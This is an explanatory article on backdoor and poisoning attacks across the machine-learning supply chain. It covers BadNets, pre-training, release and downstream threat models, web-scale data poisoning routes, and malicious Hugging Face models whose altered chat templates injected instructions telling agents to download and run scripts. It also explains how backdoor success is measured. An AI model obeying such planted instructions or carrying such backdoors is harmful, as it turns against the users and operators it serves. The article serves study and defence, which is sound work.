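# Backdoor threats across the machine-learning model supply chain: pre-training, release and downstream phases

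## What a model backdoor is and how a model passes from raw data to a finished product

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule. When a particular signal appears in the input, the model does something an attacker chose, and the rest of the time it behaves as its owner expects. The standard example is a classifier for American road signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a dataset of 8,612 pictures to train a neural network to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. Into the training pictures they slipped copies of stop signs with a yellow square near the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, and they labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs the resulting network was right 89.3% of the time, against 90.0% for a network they trained honestly. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit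 signs. The three researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

The yellow square is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. In an image classifier the trigger is often a small patch, and in a language model it is usually a string of text. "Speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered images to receive. Slipping in the mislabelled copies is a form of poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples so that the trained model acquires a backdoor. Researchers report the amount of poison as a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned examples. In a very large dataset, a tiny poisoning rate can still mean many poisoned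 examples. An attacker who controls the trained model can also add a backdoor without changing the data, by editing the model's weights, the numbers that training normally sets.

Gu and colleagues defined the attacker's goal as two conditions. The model must be accurate enough on the user's own held-out test data for the user to accept it, and its output on any input with the trigger must differ from that of an honestly trained model. Routine testing misses the backdoor because the user does not know the trigger, so the test set does not contain it. Inspecting the network's structure does not reveal the backdoor either, because the attacker changes only the weights. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner of the image worked as a trigger.

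### Adversarial examples and malware

Stickers on stop signs also appear in research on adversarial examples, which are easy to confuse with backdoors. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as an input whose classification an attacker can switch to a class of their choice, often with a very small change. The attacker searches for a pattern that exploits existing errors in an untampered model, and researchers have done this to road signs with black and white stickers. A backdoor attacker can choose any trigger but needs more access, because they must tamper with the training data or the model itself.

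The yellow square shows the difference. An honestly trained network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when signs carried the square, presumably because it covers part of the sign. Accuracy fell to 1.3% for a network that Gu and colleagues had backdoored to misclassify every such sign. They describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, and they expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because neural networks are meant to pick out some property of an input and treat it specially.

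A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware. Many model files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when someone opens the file, and attackers have uploaded malicious pickle files to public sites. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an incident known as nullifAI on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The SafeTensors format prevents this kind of attack by storing only the model's numbers and no executable code, but it doesn't prevent backdoors, because a backdoor is part of those numbers.

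Surveys tend to group malicious model behaviour with vulnerable code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts both under supply-chain compromise, and several of the controls it lists, such as sandboxed loading and dependency scanning, deal with the code. Digital signatures help protect against substitution in transit, but if a model already had a backdoor when its publisher signed it, a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since.

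### The model supply chain

*BadNets* was influential because it explained where the danger comes from. Training a large network took weeks on many processors, so users either paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a ready-made network and adapted it to their own task, a practice known as transfer learning. Either way, someone else had produced the weights. Gu and colleagues used the term "model supply chain", by analogy with physical goods, for the process of finding, downloading and retraining models.

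They also tested whether a backdoor would survive that process. A user downloads the backdoored American network, keeps the layers that extract visual features, and retrains the last three layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which fall into five categories instead of three. This version of the attack aimed only to cause wrong answers, with no target class. The resulting Swedish network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a Swedish network adapted from a clean American one, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived, but its effect was much weaker. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened attack, in which the researchers multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20. This reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones.

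The Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular source of ready-made models at the time, hosted 39 of them. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than two million public models on its site in 2025, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) puts the number of public model repositories at 2.96 million by August 2026.

*Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) divides the chain into three phases. In the pre-training phase, a model owner trains a general model on a large, mostly unlabelled dataset. In the release phase, the owner publishes the trained model for others to download, or a third party re-publishes it. In the downstream phase, a user adapts the model to a particular task with further data. An attacker can act in any phase, with different powers in each.

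### An image model, from photographs to classifier

MAE (masked autoencoder) is one of the two models that Shen and colleagues attacked. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. MAE's pre-training ignores the labels and trains the model to fill in missing pieces of the photographs.

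The training procedure divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and hides a random 75% of them. The encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into a list of numbers called features, receives only the remaining 49. A second, much smaller network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to predict the pixels of the 147 hidden patches. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error on those patches. It uses no labels describing what the pictures show, but reconstructing most of a dog from a quarter of its patches requires features that capture something about dogs.

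The hidden share is so high because images are repetitive. If only a few patches were missing, the model could fill each gap by extending the lines and textures next to it, and would learn very little. He and colleagues contrast this with BERT, a language model trained on a similar fill-in task in which typically only 15% of the text is hidden. Words carry more information than patches, so predicting even a few missing words is hard.

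The other model under attack, the context autoencoder (CAE), also uses masked image modeling, which like MAE pre-trains a model by having it reconstruct hidden patches. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, hid 98 of the 196 patches, or half, compared with three quarters for MAE. For each hidden patch, their model has to predict the features the encoder would have produced and a code from a fixed visual vocabulary.

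Contrastive learning, the approach that dominated before, trains an encoder by comparing images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The encoder learns to give the two copies similar features and to keep them apart from the copies of every other photograph in the batch, which number 8,190 at the default batch size of 4,096 photographs. It therefore learns features for whatever remains recognisable after the alterations, which need not be the object in the picture. Crops of one photograph tend to share a range of colours, for instance, so without the colour distortion a network could match them by colour alone.

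This difference in training input matters for backdoors. A contrastive encoder receives whole crops of a picture, while MAE's encoder receives only a scattered quarter of the picture, so a small trigger patch is usually hidden from it.

When pre-training ends, MAE's owner discards the decoder and posts the encoder's weights on a public hub. A downstream user might want to sort pictures into ten everyday classes, such as those in CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images. The user runs labelled pictures through the downloaded encoder and trains a small classifier on the resulting features. Shen and colleagues train only this classifier in the downstream phase of their experiments. The encoder doesn't change, so everything in it, including anything unwanted, ends up in the finished product.

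Users with more computing power can retrain the encoder as well. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a large network retrained this way on ImageNet reached 84.9% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, while the same network trained from scratch reached 82.5% after 200 passes. Gains like that are why people build on other people's weights.

### A language model, from web text to assistant

Few developers document every stage of a language model's development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also published the data and intermediate versions. In pre-training, the larger of the two model sizes, with 32 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) on about 5.5 trillion tokens, much of it from crawled web pages and academic PDFs. Two shorter stages followed. The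 first, which the developers call midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and the second used long documents. The result was a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice at answering requests.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, those answers included long stretches of written reasoning. Preference training comes next, in this case using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers where one is better than the other. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers that pass a check, such as a correct result to a mathematics problem. Post-training took about 9 days on the institute's cluster, compared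 with about 47 days for everything before it.

The institute then published the weights. A company that downloads the finished assistant can fine-tune it again, for example on its own support tickets. This step is the downstream phase that Shen and colleagues describe.

The three-phase scheme has no phase for the developer's own post-training, because it was designed for image encoders that are released without further training after pre-training. Post-training happens before the finished assistant is released, so its timing places it with the making of the model. Technically, though, it closely resembles what the company with the support tickets does, since both continue training a general model on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

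Developers can also release a model at several points in its training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside language models, used models whose developers had published a version after every stage. OLMo 2 7B is available as a base model and in versions after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO and then through a final alignment stage. The smaller Olmo 3 base model has two full lines of post-training and a third that skips SFT. Someone who downloads that base model and runs SFT on its developer's public data is a downstream user, although the developer did much the same thing earlier. The boundary between pre-training and post-training is also unclear, since Olmo 3's midtraining deliberately included instruction examples and reasoning traces.

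To judge exposure, it helps to ask who chose the data and how many products inherit the result. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that pre-training text comes from the public web, where an attacker can post, while developers usually curate post-training data privately. A poisoned example in a developer's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set would affect the model much as it would in a customer's fine-tuning set, but it would be harder to insert and would reach everyone who downloads the assistant instead of one customer. Experiments on poisoned fine-tuning data are therefore relevant to both cases, if readers account for the difference in access.

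Post-training also makes the attack harder for someone who planted a backdoor earlier. An image encoder that the downstream user leaves fixed keeps its backdoor by default, whereas post-training a language model changes the weights that hold the backdoor. Hu and colleagues took models of up to 4 billion parameters from poisoned pre-training through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and measured the backdoor after each stage. It barely showed in the base models, which had not yet learned the finished agent's conversation format, so testing only those models would have largely missed it. It emerged after SFT.

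## Who can tamper with what at each phase

A threat model briefly describes an attack to guard against, including who the attacker is, what they can change, what they know and what they want. For backdoors, it should also cover how the trigger will reach the model, since a backdoor that nobody can activate does no harm. A practical way to start is to list everything that went into the model, including the downloaded weights, the files that came with them and each dataset, noting who made each item and who could have changed it since.

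Shen and colleagues described threat models for all three phases of the image-model supply chain. In every phase the attacker wants the finished classifier to have a backdoor, but the attacker's access and knowledge differ. The table follows their scheme, and its last column adds some people they don't mention.

| Phase | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does not know | Who it could be |
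|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream | A few examples in the task's training set, labels included | The task | The pre-trained model and the data behind it | Contributor to an open dataset, labelling contractor, data vendor |
| Release | All of the model's weights | The model itself | The pre-training data, the user's data and how the user will train | Dishonest model provider, uploader who re-publishes a model on a hub |
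| Pre-training | A small share of the unlabelled data | Which public sources developers tend to collect | The model's settings, and whether the poison will get in at all | Web author, commenter, buyer of an expired web domain |

A downstream attacker does not need to see the model. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a plausible attack in which the attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers already trust.

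The release attacker has access to every weight and may need to change very few of them. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. However, this attacker doesn't know what the user plans to build. In the image attack that Shen and colleagues used, the attacker adjusts the encoder so that triggered pictures get features similar to those of a reference picture from the target class. The attacker therefore has to guess which classes the user's classifier will include. If the reference picture shows a truck and the user builds a flower classifier, the triggered pictures can't be classified as trucks.

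Re-publishing someone else's model attracts no suspicion because it is common. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* puts the number of quantized models on Hugging Face at over 180,000 in January 2026. Third parties re-upload many of these compressed copies, which run on smaller machines. Modified models are common too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety guardrails removed.

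For language models, Hu and colleagues describe a pre-training attacker who can only add documents to the corpus, up to 0.1% of it. The attacker has no access to the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the training recipe or the format in which the finished assistant will receive conversations. The budget is still large in absolute terms, since 0.1% of the 100-billion-token corpus in these experiments is 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also assume that the poison gets into the corpus, so their experiments don't test whether an attacker could get it there.

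### Difficulty and reach

Shen and colleagues rank the downstream attack as the easiest and the pre-training attack as the hardest, mainly because of labels. A downstream attacker can give each poisoned picture both the trigger and the target label, and the user's own training connects them. The release attacker has more power over the model, but the user then trains a classifier on data the attacker has never seen. Shen and colleagues attribute the attack's uneven results to this. In the pre-training phase there are no labels to falsify, so the attacker can only add the trigger to pictures of the target class and hope the model learns to treat it as part of how that class looks. Masking makes this harder because it often hides the trigger.

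This ranking covers only how hard it is to make a backdoor work once the attacker has access. Getting access can be hardest in the downstream phase, since adding examples to a hospital's private training set may take an insider or a break-in.

The ranking also fits image encoders better than chat assistants. Someone who publishes a backdoored assistant already has a fair idea of how people will use it, and many users will run it without further training. For such models, the release phase may well be the easiest of the three for an attacker.

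By contrast, a successful attack at an earlier phase can affect more products. A poisoned fine-tuning set usually affects one product, though a labelling contractor with many clients could affect more. A poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) affects everyone who builds on it. Poisoned pre-training data can affect the most products, because developers share sources. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the text collection behind Olmo 3, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used collections. One poisoned page in the archive could end up in several developers' training data if it gets past each developer's filters.

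### Getting poison into web-scale data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that a large literature on poisoning had for years assumed an attacker could modify the training set. They asked whether anyone could, and found two ways to do it.

Anyone who buys an expired domain may be able to tamper with image data used in pre-training. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. When the registration of a domain on the list lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million pictures, cost less than $60 a year. The buyer can't alter the captions but can choose addresses whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini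 and colleagues bought some of these domains, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

The second way to poison training data was through Wikipedia, because developers train models on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot process copies an article stays in that snapshot permanently. Attackers can predict when that copying will happen. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, although they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that.

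After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six image datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, for each picture, so that download software can reject any picture that has changed. The check also rejects a lot of good data, because harmless resizing changes the fingerprint too. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain trick and found none. The one domain in the 2018 dataset that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

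Expired domains and Wikipedia cover only a small part of what language models learn from. Graf and colleagues studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Their attacker is a web user with software that posts comments in bulk. To estimate how often a planted comment would reach a training set, they multiplied three numbers:

- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
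- When they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with poisoned text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the surviving comments were on pages that passed the Dolma 3 filters.

The product is about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues assumed the attacker was aiming for 250 poisoned documents, a figure from earlier backdoor experiments, and concluded that the attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. But most of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who skipped them would succeed about 4% of the time (71.9% of 5.5%), and at that rate would need about 6,300 comments to reach 250.

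Real attackers would probably have less success than these results suggest, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and their scan could not detect spam protection that runs on a site's server. They also tested only one developer's filters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a further test, this rewriting removed the odd-looking strings but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Losing those strings would matter for a backdoor whose trigger is a strange string of characters. Online adverts did not work as a way to insert text into the training data, because Common Crawl's saved copy of a page does not include the advert's text.

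*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that website owners can get misleading text into pre-training data. It traces the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Some of these tools trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and one feeds it plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools. Zhang and colleagues also searched a part of FineWeb containing more than 443 million documents and found one page from a maze. These pages contain nonsense and errors, not triggers, and the researchers did not train a model on them. They also ran three published sets of backdoor data through standard filters, and the poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts. Such filters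 mostly check whether a document looks well formed, and a poisoned document can look normal.

### Malicious files, altered templates and backdoored weights

The release phase has had real attacks, but the known ones did not depend on backdoored weights. On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five of them were malicious and had 2,428 downloads in total. The site counts downloads, so fewer people may have been affected than the title suggests. All five used GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious.

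Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows trojan attached to the end, past the point where model-running software stops reading. This type of trojan gives an outsider remote control of the computer. The account later changed the models' chat templates, which are small programs stored with a language model that assemble the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The new templates added an instruction for the model to start every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan if the user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that people who had downloaded the models before 26 November got the trojan without the command.

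The other three models, from the account timdedid, used only the template. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a fake instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

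The trojan is ordinary malware packaged in a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another November case, in which a fake model contained a program for stealing passwords and keys in place of weights. Security tools can scan for such code without being designed for language models, although compression hid one of the Mir2k trojans from antivirus software. The SafeTensors format prevents attackers from attaching a program to the end of a model file, because its loader rejects any file with leftover data.

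An altered template is closer to a backdoor. The models behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and a user would have seen no sign of the added instruction in the chat window. But the rule that added it was in a short piece of readable code outside the weights. A user can compare a template with the developer's original, as Pillar Security recommends, and replacing the altered template ends the attack. SafeTensors doesn't protect against this, since models in that format also come with chat templates, in a separate file.

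Nobody can find a backdoor in the weights this way, and using a clean template or rebuilding the file doesn't remove it. Scanners for weights exist, but the Malspark scan looked only for hidden data and suspicious templates, so it could have missed any number of models with backdoors in their weights.

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an attacker planting a backdoor in a model's weights and using it against real users. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says that tampering of this kind "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration whose creators uploaded an altered model that produced a false claim and otherwise looked like the original. Microsoft had to plant its own backdoors to test its scanner. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few people have searched for such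 backdoors at scale.

### A worked threat model

An imaginary online shop downloads an open assistant from a model hub, buys 20,000 example support conversations from a data vendor and fine-tunes the assistant on them. The finished assistant can approve refunds of up to $200. An attacker wants refunds without returning any goods, and wants the assistant to approve whatever a support message asks for if it contains a harmless-looking trigger phrase. Delivering the trigger is easy, because any customer can write to the shop.

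The bought conversations are the first concern. The vendor's staff, its freelance writers and anyone who contributed to public data that the vendor resells could add examples in which the phrase leads to a refund. They know the task from the conversations, and they control both the customer's message and the answer. They may not know which model the shop uses, but the downstream attack on image models worked without that knowledge, even when only 0.1% of the training pictures were poisoned. In the shop's data, that share would be 20 conversations. The image result doesn't show whether 20 would be enough for a language model, but they would be hard to find. An employee who reads 200 conversations chosen at random has about an 18% chance of opening at least one of them. The shop should ask the vendor who wrote the conversations and where any public data came from.

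The downloaded assistant's developer had full control of its weights, as did whoever uploaded the copy that the shop downloaded, if that was someone else. Neither has seen the shop's refund rules, but either could plant a more general backdoor, such as a phrase that makes the assistant obey any request, and hope that it survives the fine-tuning. The shop can rule out third-party uploaders by downloading from the developer's own account. It should also compare the chat template with the developer's published version. Neither step reveals a backdoor that was in the weights from the start, so the shop still can't rule out the developer.

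Web authors and commenters whose text the developer collected also belong on the list, but they are the least likely to target this shop's refunds because they have probably never heard of it. The shop can do very little about them. It can't read trillions of tokens, and switching to another open model may not help, since that model may have learned from the same crawl. But the $200 ceiling limits the damage from each refund, wherever a backdoor came from.

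The shop should redo the exercise if it ever lets the assistant run commands on its servers. An attacker would no longer need to know anything about refunds, because a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a script is useful against almost any company. Hu and colleagues planted such a backdoor in their own models through pre-training text alone. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can have the same result.

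## How to measure whether a backdoor works

The online shop can't measure a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know. Researchers can, because they plant the backdoors themselves. They usually also train a second model in the same way but without the attack, and run both models on inputs with and without the trigger. The comparison gives four figures:

- Attack success rate (ASR) = triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker wants ÷ all triggered inputs in the test
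- Baseline ASR = the same fraction for the clean model
- Lift = ASR − baseline ASR, in percentage points
- Change in clean accuracy = the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary inputs − the clean model's accuracy on them

An attacker wants a high attack success rate (ASR) and almost no change in clean accuracy. Lift, the ASR minus the same rate on a clean model, measures how much of the success the attack caused. For a release-phase attack on image encoders, *BadEncoder* (2021) reports an ASR of 99.73% on STL10, a ten-class image dataset, against a baseline of 10.38%. The lift is 89.35 points, so the attack accounts for most of the ASR. A company that downloads a suspicious model usually can't calculate the lift, even if it learns the trigger, because it has no clean version of the same model.

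### Scoring an encoder on a task the attacker never saw

An encoder can't assign a picture to the target class without a classifier, so for release and pre-training attacks, Shen and colleagues computed all four figures on the finished downstream model. The results depend on the user's classes, pictures and classifier, none of which the attacker saw, so the same encoder can have a different attack success rate (ASR) in each product built on it.

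The nine-trigger poisoning of MAE puts nine copies of a coloured patch on each poisoned picture. The table gives the results for four tasks, which show how large the differences can be. CIFAR100 has 100 classes of everyday pictures, and ImageNet20 is a 20-class subset of ImageNet.

| Task | ASR | Baseline ASR | Lift (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 98.89% | 57.04% | 41.85 | +0.34 |
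| STL10 | 97.74% | 17.51% | 80.23 | −3.19 |
| ImageNet20 | 61.00% | 8.10% | 52.90 | +1.10 |
| CIFAR100 | 19.44% | 1.84% | 17.60 | +0.22 |

CIFAR10 has the highest ASR, just ahead of STL10. But the clean model already put 57.04% of the triggered CIFAR10 images in the target class, so those can't be attributed to the poison. Ranked by lift, STL10 is first by a wide margin and CIFAR10 is third.

Lift can also mislead, because a high baseline limits how large it can be. On CIFAR10 the attack achieved 97% of the maximum possible lift of 42.96 points. On STL10 it achieved 80.23 of a possible 82.49 points, also 97%. The poisoning was about equally effective on both tasks, and the lifts differ because the clean models had different baselines. Lift is better for judging what the poisoning did, but the 98.89% attack success rate matters more to someone deciding whether to use the CIFAR10 classifier,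 since anyone who shows it the patch will almost always get the target class.

Lift can also be negative. When Shen and colleagues used a white square as the trigger for pre-training poisoning, the ASR on STL10 was 7.19%, compared with 13.36% for the clean model.

The changes in clean accuracy are small enough to be mostly noise. The size of the 3.19-point drop on STL10 depends on the baseline, which is a clean accuracy of 65.58%. The comparison for single-trigger poisoning gives a clean accuracy of 62.83% on the same task. The choice of poisoning method can't explain that difference, because a clean model isn't trained on poisoned data. Against the lower baseline, the drop would be 0.44 points.

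### Why clean models respond to triggers

A baseline of 57% is surprising in a ten-class task, especially as the patch is an enlarged random grid of 16 colours that wasn't designed to resemble the target class, airplanes. The clean model was fairly weak, classifying 69% of ordinary CIFAR10 pictures correctly, since its encoder was pre-trained on only 20 ImageNet classes. The pattern also seems to matter, because a white square gave a baseline of 34.75% on the same task. With the publicly released MAE, pre-trained on all of ImageNet, the white-square baseline was only 10.00%. Better pre-training may explain that difference, but that test used trucks as its target class, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

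Models that nobody has tampered with can have much worse weaknesses. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched for triggers in 54 clean models from trusted sources (40 for images and 14 for text). They found 315 in total, with at least one in every model, and call them inherent backdoors because nobody planted them. One image classifier assigned 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, the word "tomatoes" caused errors on 90% of two test sets.

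To find a trigger for an image model, the researchers used ordinary pictures, at most a few hundred for most trigger types. They repeatedly adjusted the trigger to make the model choose the target class more often, with a penalty that kept the change no larger than in a comparable planted backdoor. Inherent backdoors therefore resemble adversarial examples, except that one pattern or rule works on most inputs. On 20 clean CIFAR10 models, the ASR for patches averaged 88.31%. Because the search optimizes the trigger, the ASRs it produces are close to a worst case and don't predict the baseline for a patch that an attacker picks without such a search.

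Tao and colleagues think the training data is the main cause. They trained three models on different random 80% samples of the same data and searched each one for a trigger. All the triggers were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two models with an ASR between 80.9% and 96.3%. The models had probably learned the same superficial cues. Model architecture and training methods also had some effect.

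A useful baseline needs a clean model with the same data and training recipe as the backdoored one, because a guess based on the number of classes isn't good enough. Inherent backdoors also complicate detection, because a scanner may flag a model that nobody attacked. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, treats such false alarms as a primary concern.

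### Leaving out the target class

Some baseline attack success rates (ASRs) are high only because researchers include test images that already belong to the target class. If the target class is airplanes, every airplane picture with the trigger that a clean model classifies correctly is counted as a success for the attacker. A perfect classifier that ignores the trigger will therefore have an ASR of 10% if there are ten equally common classes, and 1% if there are 100.

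Shen and colleagues report exactly these baselines for the released MAE, 10.00% on CIFAR10 and STL10 and 1.00% on CIFAR100. They probably left the target-class pictures in the test set. The clean CIFAR10 classifier misclassified about 12% of ordinary pictures, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 1.4% of non-target pictures would be assigned to the target class.

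*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gives a definition that avoids the problem:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class, given that y ≠ target class ]

Here x is a test picture, y is its true label, T(x) is the picture with the trigger added and f is the model. The correction matters much more for a weak attack than for one that nearly always works. If a backdoor moves 20% of the other classes' pictures into the target class and the model still classifies every target-class picture correctly, a ten-class test that includes the target class gives an ASR of 28%. Subtracting the 10% baseline gives a lift of 18 points, which is much closer to 20% but slightly too low.

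### Measures for language models

A chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes, so researchers have to decide what counts as success. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, a change that is easy to check. Hu and colleagues searched their agent's answers for the attacker's command, then had another language model judge a sample of the matches. For their more effective poison design, the judge rated at least 93.7% of the sampled matches as commands that would run.

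Less clear-cut behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, needs a human or automated judge, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result:

measured ASR = (true-positive rate × true ASR) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR))

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, a model with no backdoor will have a measured ASR of 5%. If the judge has the same error rates on the clean and backdoored models, subtracting the baseline removes these false positives, but the resulting lift will still be too small. If the error rates differ between models, the comparison is invalid. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The example concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts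 that get a model to break its own rules, but the same arithmetic applies to backdoors.

Researchers also need to know the false-activation rate, which is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it was at most 0.06% of answers after post-training. Souly and colleagues instead report what they call clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free outputs in which the model does not switch language. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore means a false-activation rate of 1%. Their clean accuracy doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct.

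A stricter test uses inputs that look like the trigger but aren't. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of these inputs on which the backdoor stays inactive. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an early version, in which the trigger is a "key" and the attacker wants a success rate of 0% with a wrong key. Low near-trigger accuracy is bad for the attacker because users or testers may set off the backdoor by accident. In one set of runs by Souly and colleagues, near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat after poisoning but soon recovered when training continued on clean data. That recovery would make the backdoor harder to set off by accident.

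The tester has to know how broad the trigger is before choosing near-triggers. One trigger used by Hu and colleagues is any file path containing a particular company's name. Paths absent from the poisoned data worked as well as paths in it, so a new path with the same name is still the trigger. A path with another company's name would be a better near-trigger.

For a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, there is no specific output to search for. Researchers use perplexity instead, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens:

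perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Each p is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Random text has very high perplexity because the model assigns tiny probabilities to its tokens.

Souly and colleagues generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger raised average perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and in their successful attacks the final rise was above 200. This measure isn't directly comparable with an ASR, which is a percentage, and it doesn't show how many prompts produced gibberish. If perplexity went from 10 to 1,000 on a quarter of the prompts and didn't change on the rest, the average would still rise by almost 250.

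### One attempt or 32

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a triggered prompt can activate a backdoor on one attempt and fail on the next. Hu and colleagues ran each of about 1,000 triggered prompts 32 times. Their Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contained the attacker's command, and their Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers did. For their largest model and the company-name trigger, Pass@1 was 50.9% and Pass@32 was 92.7%. The attack success rate (ASR) of roughly 92% in their abstract is a Pass@32 figure.

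If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.99^32, or about 27.5%.

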